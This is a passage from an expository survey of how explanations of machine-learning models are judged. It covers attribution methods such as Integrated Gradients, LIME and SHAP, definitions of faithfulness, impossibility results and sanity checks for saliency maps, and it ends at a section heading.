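# What a Good Model Explanation Must Do: Faithfulness, Meaningfulness and Generality

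## What a model explanation is and what is asked of it

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account, in words or pictures, of why the model produced a particular output. The model is a function $f$ with parameters fitted to training data. It takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, a sound clip or a row of a table, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for each of a thousand possible labels. Anyone who has the parameters can compute $f(x)$ exactly. But a neural network often has millions of parameters, and a printout of the arithmetic is no use to a doctor deciding whether to act on the output, or to an engineer who suspects that the output depends on a chance pattern in the training data.

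*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that labels landscape photographs by biome. Suppose the classifier returns "savannah" for a photograph of a zebra on dry grass. The output might depend on the zebra, the grass, or a yellowish tint common to the savannah photographs in the training set. The label is the same in all three cases, but it could differ between them for a photograph of a zebra in a zoo.

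Some models need no separate explanation, such as a small decision tree, which a reader can follow from root to leaf. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this transparency and distinguishes it from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information out of a finished model, often without showing how the model works inside. The usual methods for image classifiers are post-hoc. They are also local, meaning that they concern one input rather than the model's general behaviour.

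### Methods that work on pixels

The photograph is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per pixel, and $f(x)$ is the score for the label "savannah". A pixel-based method returns either an *attribution map*, which scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the output, or a mask that marks some pixels as relevant.

The simplest attribution map uses gradients. It shows the size of the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, as brightness, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced this as the "class saliency map" in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). These maps tend to be noisy.

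Grad-CAM gives a coarser picture that is usually easier to read. A convolutional network turns the image, layer by layer, into stacks of smaller grids called feature maps. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the method in three steps. Grad-CAM first takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in a chosen layer, typically the last convolutional one. It then averages each map's gradients over the grid to get one weight per map. Finally, it sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. Enlarging the result to the size of the photograph produces the heatmap.

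Integrated Gradients compares the photograph with a reference image $x'$, often an all-black one, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores $\phi_i$ add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method divides an exact quantity among the pixels. The method also depends on the reference, and Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that there is no clear best choice of reference.

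Other methods remove parts of the image and run the model again. The simplest, occlusion, covers a patch with, say, a grey square, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the whole image.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) cuts the photograph into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who devised LIME, report in *Why Should I Trust You?* that explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

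Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of an image part is the change in the model's output when that part is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the parts one by one. Computing it exactly generally takes a number of model runs that grows as $2^n$ for $n$ parts. Kolek and colleagues consider this infeasible for about 50 parts or more, so practitioners estimate the values or work with large patches.

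Optimised masks turn the search for an explanation into a minimisation problem. A mask $s$ has an entry between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with something else, $v$. Fong and Vedaldi proposed two "deletion games" in 2017: find the smallest region whose deletion makes the score collapse, or the largest region whose deletion leaves the score about the same. The *rate-distortion explanation* follows the game in which the score must survive. In the version of Kolek and colleagues it minimises

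$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(f(x),\, f(x \odot s + (1-s)\odot v)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1 ,$$

where $d$ measures how far the output has moved, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping pixels. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and masks all need some *fill-in* for what they remove, and the answer can change with it.

### Scores for every part, or a set of relevant parts

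An attribution map and a mask can look alike, with the zebra lit up and the grass dark, but they are different kinds of claim. In an artificially simple case, a photograph contains two zebras, and the classifier gives "savannah" a score of 1 if at least one is visible and 0 if neither is. Occlusion assigns each zebra zero, because the score stays at 1 when only one is covered. Shapley values assign each zebra one half, because it raises the score from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it appears first and adds nothing in the half where it appears second. The smallest set of parts that keeps the output unchanged contains only one zebra, which can be either of the two.

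All three results are correct. Occlusion gives the effect of losing one part while the rest stay, Shapley values divide the credit among the parts, and the set identifies enough evidence to secure the output. Kolek and colleagues state that the entries of their mask do not add up to the model's output or estimate individual contributions. They think a set suits images better because people can interpret groups of pixels but not single pixels. But in the zebra case, someone who reads the mask as a map would wrongly conclude that the other zebra was irrelevant.

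Real methods also disagree a good deal. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a part to be absent. That fairly describes the zebras, but a user with several heatmaps still has no way to choose between them without an independent statement of what an explanation has to achieve.

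### Where the criteria come from

Such statements predate heatmaps. In the 1990s, people often tried to explain a neural network by building a second model, either a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, that a person could read and that gave nearly the same outputs as the network. They called this rule extraction. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented Trepan, a program that feeds inputs to the network, records the labels it returns and grows a decision tree from them. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), listed four requirements for any rule extraction program. Experts in the domain should be able to understand its rules (comprehensibility), and the rules should accurately model the network (fidelity). The program should handle large inputs and large networks (scalability),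 and it should not require a special training procedure or a particular architecture (generality).

Craven drew the inputs he fed to the network from a model of the *data distribution* rather than evenly from everything the network accepts. The data distribution is the probabilities with which inputs occur in the setting the network was trained for. A tree small enough to read often cannot match the network on every input, so he wanted it to match on the inputs most likely to occur.

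Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, added a fifth criterion, accuracy, which is the ability of the extracted rules to predict unseen examples correctly. They complained that most researchers had tested comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy but neglected the other two. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, reproduced the list and graded their own rule-extraction program by it. Their results show why accuracy does not fit the list well. One task was to predict, four weeks ahead, whether an unusually large share of interviewees would name a given car brand first. For Hyundai, an averaged group of neural networks was right in 74 per cent of the 50 test weeks, and the rule extracted from those networks was right in 94 per cent. The rule and the networks must therefore have disagreed in at least ten weeks. The rule forecasts much better than the networks,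 and for that reason it describes them poorly. Accuracy measures agreement with actual outcomes rather than with the model, which is what fidelity measures, and later lists omit it.

Ribeiro and colleagues carried the demands over from whole models to single predictions. An explanation must be interpretable, which they tie to the limits of the particular user: nobody can take in hundreds of weighted features, however exact the weights. It must have local fidelity, that is, match the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input in question. The method should be model-agnostic, treating any model as a black box, and it should offer some global perspective on the model as well. LIME builds the tension between fidelity and interpretability into its objective. Out of a family of simple models it picks the candidate $g$ for which the sum

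$$L_x(f, g) + C(g)$$

is smallest, where $L_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $C$ measures how complicated $g$ is. Ribeiro and colleagues concede a limit that no setting of this trade-off removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain the label, since the tint belongs to no patch in particular. The *units of explanation*, the parts to which an explanation refers, have to be capable of expressing what the model responds to.

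Two years later Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, drew a similar list from the literature. They ask for fidelity, which they call arguably the most important property, and for interpretability, which they divide into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous) and parsimony (it is simple, to a degree that depends on the user). They also ask for generalizability, meaning the range of network architectures a method can handle, and explanatory power, roughly the number of different kinds of question it can answer. Dasgupta and colleagues list only two requirements: an explanation should make sense to a human user and should accurately reflect the model. They set the first aside, arguing that "making sense" depends on the vagaries of human cognition and is hard to pin down, and spend their paper on the second. Much of the technical literature does the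 same, though usually less openly.

Until then, generality had mostly meant working with many kinds of model. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, also wanted explanations to work with many kinds of data. Their ideal is an approach that works in any domain and with any method, runs efficiently and has a sound theoretical basis. They tested their own approach on recordings of musical instruments and simulated maps of radio signal strength in cities. Kolek and colleagues extended it so that its units could be wavelets, frequencies or buildings instead of pixels.

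Both papers also require the altered inputs on which an explanation relies to be realistic. A photograph with half its patches greyed out may resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's output for it may be weak evidence about why the intact photograph got its label. Craven kept to likely inputs to save space in his tree. Both papers instead give validity as the reason, which is a much stronger claim because it implies that explanations computed on unrealistic inputs may be wrong about the model, not just wasteful.

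### Three criteria and a loose vocabulary

Three demands recur in this history. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes what the model does. It is *meaningful* to the degree that its intended user can understand it and use it for a stated task. A method is *general* to the degree that it gives usable explanations across different kinds of data, models and tasks.

Authors use these terms inconsistently. "Fidelity" and "faithfulness" are near synonyms, but what one paper calls comprehensibility another calls interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation must be locally faithful to be "meaningful" at all, which makes faithfulness a condition of meaningfulness. A claim of generality needs the most care, because it may mean only that the method works on any neural network, not that anyone has tried it on audio.

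"Interpretability" is the most overloaded of these terms. Lipton argues that it covers several distinct ideas and that papers invoke it for different ends, including trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new situations, useful information for a decision-maker, and fairness. One of his examples shows that an explanation can serve one of these ends and fail another. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as *lower* risk because, in the training data, they had received more aggressive treatment. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. This would warn an engineer deciding whether to use the model for triage, since relying on it would take the extra treatment away. But a doctor who took the same explanation as a finding about the disease would wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients from dying of pneumonia.

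## When an explanation is faithful to the model

The explanation in the pneumonia example is faithful, although what it suggests about asthma is medically false. Faithfulness is separate from *plausibility*, which is whether an explanation looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that many papers on language models fail to distinguish the two. One of their examples is a text generator, trained on explanations people wrote, that gives reasons for a classifier's decisions. The reasons resemble those a person would give, but nothing in the generator's training ties them to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might act on a convincing but false account of the model's reasons.

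### A correct explanation that looks wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the opposite combination, an explanation that looks wrong but is faithful to the model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the held-out test posts. When they ran LIME on one prediction, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" was still an excellent predictor in that collection, because it appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that LIME had failed.

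The strangeness of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful either. An odd explanation can come from an odd model or from a faulty explanation method, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that it is hard to tell which. The word counts matter here because they are evidence from the training data, independent of LIME, that the oddity comes from the model.

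Any test that compares explanations with human expectations fails when a model relies on a shortcut like this one. Some researchers measure how much of an image's attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may also affect the model's prediction. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution went to the leaf. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Human labels do not help either, because they describe what the model should do, and an explanation must also work when the model is wrong.

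They also do not accept users' success as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who trust the sensible-looking highlights make better decisions with this system because the highlights indicate whether the model is right. Yet every highlight is false as an account of why the model made its prediction.

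Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation leaves things out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can refute almost any method with a single counterexample. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. The proposal is sensible but needs a scale, which they left for others to define, and the existing formal definitions measure quite different things.

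### Reproducing the model's outputs

The oldest definition treats the explanation as a second model $g$ and asks how often its outputs match those of $f$. If $\mu$ is the distribution of test inputs, the fidelity of $g$ is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[g(x) = f(x)\big].$$

Craven's extracted trees aimed at this. In LIME's objective, the term $L_x$ is a weighted squared error over the altered copies $z$ of the input:

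$$L_x(f,g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z'$ records which parts of the input are still present in $z$, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and so which copies count as "near". Nothing about the model determines $\sigma$, so two users who choose different widths can get different explanations of the same prediction, each the best available for its own width.

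The result also depends on which outputs $g$ has to match. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains image classifiers through named concepts such as "bed" and "pillow", and distinguishes three strengths of imitation. The strictest requires $g$ to match all of the model's class scores on every possible image, which the paper sets aside as intractable. A weaker version minimises $\sum_x \lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert$ over a fixed set of images. The weakest requires only the same winning label on those images. The paper tests the two weaker versions on a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, using 20 common scene types and marking each concept as present or absent. Explanations fitted to all the scores were an average distance of 4.12 from the model's outputs, compared with 60.43 for explanations fitted only to the labels. With continuous concept values, which people find harder to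 read, the distances fell to 2.20 and 23.80.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs perfectly and still rely on different features. If zebras and dry grass always occur together under $\mu$, a surrogate that detects only grass will agree perfectly with a classifier that detects only zebras.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues do not require the explanation to be a model. In their framework, a function $e$ attaches a property to each input, such as "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same label:

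$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big].$$

Sufficiency widens the comparison to every input that has the property, whatever explanation the system gave for it:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ holds for } x'\big].$$

Suppose 50 test photographs contain a zebra. The system labels 40 of them "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". It labels the other ten "city" and gives the explanation "contains a fence". For the photographs with the zebra explanation, consistency is 1 and sufficiency is 40/50, or 0.8. Only the sufficiency score shows that containing a zebra is not enough to guarantee the label "savannah".

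Both numbers depend on $\mu$, so the same explanations of the same model can be more faithful in one place than in another. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which hardly matters in North America but matters a lot in Australia. They conclude that users may have to reassess faithfulness in each new setting. Faithfulness depends on more than the explanation and the model because a simple explanation always has exceptions, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

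These measures are less informative for attribution maps. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent and that LIME is not. The proof uses only the fact that SHAP's scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Shuffling the scores among the features would not change their total, so SHAP would still be perfectly consistent. Sufficiency would be a harder test, but it requires a way to tell which other inputs an explanation applies to. A heatmap of one photograph does not provide this, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess feature-importance methods on consistency alone.

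### Axioms for dividing credit

Sundararajan and colleagues took another route after failing to find an empirical test that could separate a bad explanation method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input. They stated conditions that every attribution method should meet, and derived Integrated Gradients from them. With $\phi_i(f)$ as the score of feature $i$, $x$ as the input and $x'$ as the reference input, the main conditions are:

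- *Completeness*: $\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Dummy*: if $f$ does not depend on $x_i$, then $\phi_i(f) = 0$.
- *Linearity*: $\phi_i(af_1 + bf_2) = a\,\phi_i(f_1) + b\,\phi_i(f_2)$.
- *Implementation invariance*: if $f_1$ and $f_2$ give equal outputs for every input, then $\phi_i(f_1) = \phi_i(f_2)$, however differently the two networks compute them.

Completeness implies sensitivity, which means that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients don't satisfy this requirement. For $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, with reference 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat beyond $x = 1$. Integrated Gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it gives the feature the full score of 1.

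The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. For example, for $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2)$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give half to each feature. Both answers satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Researchers also dispute some of the axioms, including the dummy axiom when an unused feature carries information about a used one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It builds explanations from functions so simple that their attribution is obvious.

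### Two networks with the same outputs

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation, a case the other definitions mostly don't address. For example, a network A that computes $x_1 + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$ and a network B that computes $x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ both always return the larger of their two inputs. For the input $(3,1)$, network A computes $3 + 0$ and network B computes $1 + 2$. Integrated Gradients, with $(0,0)$ as reference, gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 0 for both networks.

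Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and this definition does not involve the steps in between. Training can reach different parameter settings that represent the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they do not want explanations to vary with the setting reached. They therefore fault DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer and can give equivalent networks different scores.

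But someone who wants a true account of the internal computation needs the explanations of A and B to differ, because their computations differ. A method that satisfies implementation invariance must return the same explanation for both networks, so it cannot describe the steps of both. Jacovi and Goldberg seem to call for such an account when they write of a "true reasoning process". Yet the first assumption they find behind the field's tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If "reasoning process" means the steps of the calculation, networks A and B are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg present this as a working assumption of other researchers and do not defend it.

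Whether an explanation must describe a network's internal workings or only its input-output behavior depends on who will use it. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input but compute it differently. A loan applicant who asks what would change the decision can use the same explanation for both. An engineer who wants to edit or retrain one of them may need to know how it works internally, because the same edit may change the two networks in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also need an internal explanation, because they look for the parts of a network responsible for particular functions.

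An accurate account of one component can still mislead readers about how much each input matters. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of attention weights in older language models. The weights show exactly how the model combines its intermediate representations, but earlier layers may already have mixed the words together. The weights therefore may not show the importance of individual words, although many researchers read them that way.

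The axiom of implementation invariance covers only networks with equal outputs on every input, which are rare in practice. It does not cover the more common case of networks that perform about equally well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, compared networks that differed only in their random seed. All performed well, but their attribution maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. The study cites implementation invariance and treats this variation as a weakness of the maps, but the axiom does not support that conclusion. Two accurate networks may rely on different parts of the heartbeat, and then faithful maps should differ. The low correlation does show that a map from one network is poor evidence about the heart.

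### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

People usually want an attribution to predict what the model would do if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods cannot, in general, predict this better than chance.

They start from a question about local behaviour. Someone wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value $x_j$. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees the attribution and nothing else. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the user answers "falls" after seeing the attribution $\phi$. The quality of the user's rule is its worst performance over all the models in question:

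$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ rising}} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ falling}} h(\phi(f)).$$

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the axiom above, with the reference output averaged over a baseline distribution. Linearity is narrower here than in the axiom list. It means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP meet both conditions. That form of SHAP uses *interventional Shapley values*, which draw values for the removed features without regard to the kept ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for *conditional Shapley values*, which draw those values from the distribution conditional on the kept features, but they leave the proof to future work.

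Two assumptions remain. First, the feature must vary continuously around $x_j$, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood under study. A single training example or an all-black reference image outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in the chosen way near $x_j$ and continue as straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this if they use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

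Under these conditions, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives a total of 1, because each is then one half.

A model with one input shows why. If a loan applicant's income is 0 on some scale and the reference income is $-1$, completeness requires the score of income to be $f(0) - f(-1)$. Suppose two models both return 0 at the applicant's income, but around that point the output rises with income in the first and falls in the second. We can change both models well away from the applicant so that they also return 0 at the reference. Income then scores 0 in both, although both respond to it. If we instead make them return $-1$ at the reference, income scores 1 in both, even though earning slightly more lowers the output in the second. The proof uses the same method for many features. The score combines the model's value at the applicant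 with its values far away, so the distant values can be chosen to give the same score however the model behaves near the applicant.

A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the feature is irrelevant nearby. Completeness gives the size and sign of a score meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states, but that meaning concerns a comparison with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not justified in general, though it may be correct in a particular case.

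The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks need not contain the bends it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give an average-case result. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed the direction or the strength of the response to small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better on the image datasets. The image result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because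 each feature was a single pixel and few people use a heatmap to ask about one pixel.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. Gradients correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. One can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. In an example with a ten-pixel watermark and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence on the watermark over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

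This result is often summarized incorrectly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity together, but satisfying them does not answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misreport the result as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fits that description better, since it claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

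### Whether there is an agreed definition

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that feature-based explanation still has no standard formal definition after a decade of methods. They had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The 11 per cent is a rough figure, because the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, but such errors are too small to explain the gap between 11 and 56 per cent. Many papers evidently measure faithfulness without defining the goal of the explanation, and their empirical tests can contradict one another.

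It is true that faithfulness has no standard definition, though several definitions exist. Moshkovitz and Frost, who are among those making this claim, helped write the one based on consistency and sufficiency. But the definitions can lead to conflicting judgments of the same method. SHAP is perfectly consistent and satisfies completeness, yet it can do no better than random guessing on questions about small changes to the input. A single definition probably could not resolve this, because some people want a total divided among features and others want to know what happens if, for example, income rises.

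Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to specify what it explains and to whom, precisely enough that an experiment could refute it. They do not ask for a single definition. They cite counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, as a good example of a clear objective. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise researchers to specify the task before choosing a method. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls for something similar in its title.

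Theory often follows practice, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had. Deep learning methods worked long before anyone understood them, and researchers could tell they were making progress because predictions measurably improved. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed about explanations, 44 per cent reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

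## How pixel-based methods do in tests of faithfulness

Researchers who check whether an attribution map is faithful mostly run experiments. Some scramble the network and see whether the map changes. Others remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or build images in which they know the relevant pixels in advance. Each experiment produces a score that depends on both the explanation method and the experimenter's choices, such as how to compare two maps or what to replace removed pixels with, and a different choice can turn a failure into a pass.

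### Scrambling the network

A map that is faithful to a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed the map for a trained network, then replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map for the same image after each step. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. Their networks included Inception v3, a large classifier for ImageNet photographs, and small networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

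In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network with the same design that learned the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

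Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient map sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, as did those of a method that multiplies it with Grad-CAM. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a network or training data. An outline of the bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", so people wouldn't notice the problem just by looking at the maps.

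Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the shape of the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the reference image, so the photograph remains visible in the scores whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background, with a black reference, every background pixel scores exactly zero for any network.

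The later criticism mostly concerns how to measure change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two maps $A$ and $B$ are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Low similarity counts as success. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero on average, which makes this factor very small. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good performance may owe something to this.

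Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely while part of the network is still intact. They write the partly scrambled network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for the thousand classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation need not change much.

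This argument applies to the intermediate stages, but the maps from guided backpropagation still had not changed once every layer was random and nothing of $\phi$ remained. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that even this failure depends on the images. Its tests use images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network is trained to classify the digit, another to classify the shape, and a third keeps its random weights. Maps for the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those for the random network. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did plain gradients. Maps probably have less room to differ when a photograph has one prominent object in the middle.

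Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One was to average the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse. The largest difference in similarity between any two methods fell from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from about 0.38 to 0.34 on another, so this noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

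The other repair drops the comparison of two maps. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat e$ is the map for the random one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the histogram of scores. Pure noise is equally disordered both times, so it scores about zero instead of winning. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was best across all networks and datasets. The repair has a weakness of its own. A network with random weights is still a definite function, and nothing guarantees that a faithful map of it is more disordered than a faithful map of the trained network.

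Researchers still use the test, but with more reservations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists it as a measure of fidelity, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites its shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic. The result still depends heavily on how similarity is measured, as *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows. After full randomisation, the map built into its model had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

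Two maps can have a high cosine similarity and still disagree about which patch matters most. For example, if four patches have the scores (12, 10, 10, 10) in one map and (10, 10, 10, 12) in another, the cosine similarity is 440/444, or about 0.99. Smooth maps without negative scores tend to be similar by this measure because most of each map is a common background level.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the heatmaps instead of the heatmaps themselves. It represents an attribution as a large set of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the distributions of paths in the trained and the randomised network. This distance separates the two networks even where their heatmaps look alike, so some information about the weights is evidently lost when a method adds up the paths into one score per pixel. A heatmap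 that hardly changes may therefore come from a calculation that changed a great deal, but a user who sees only the heatmap can't see that change.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

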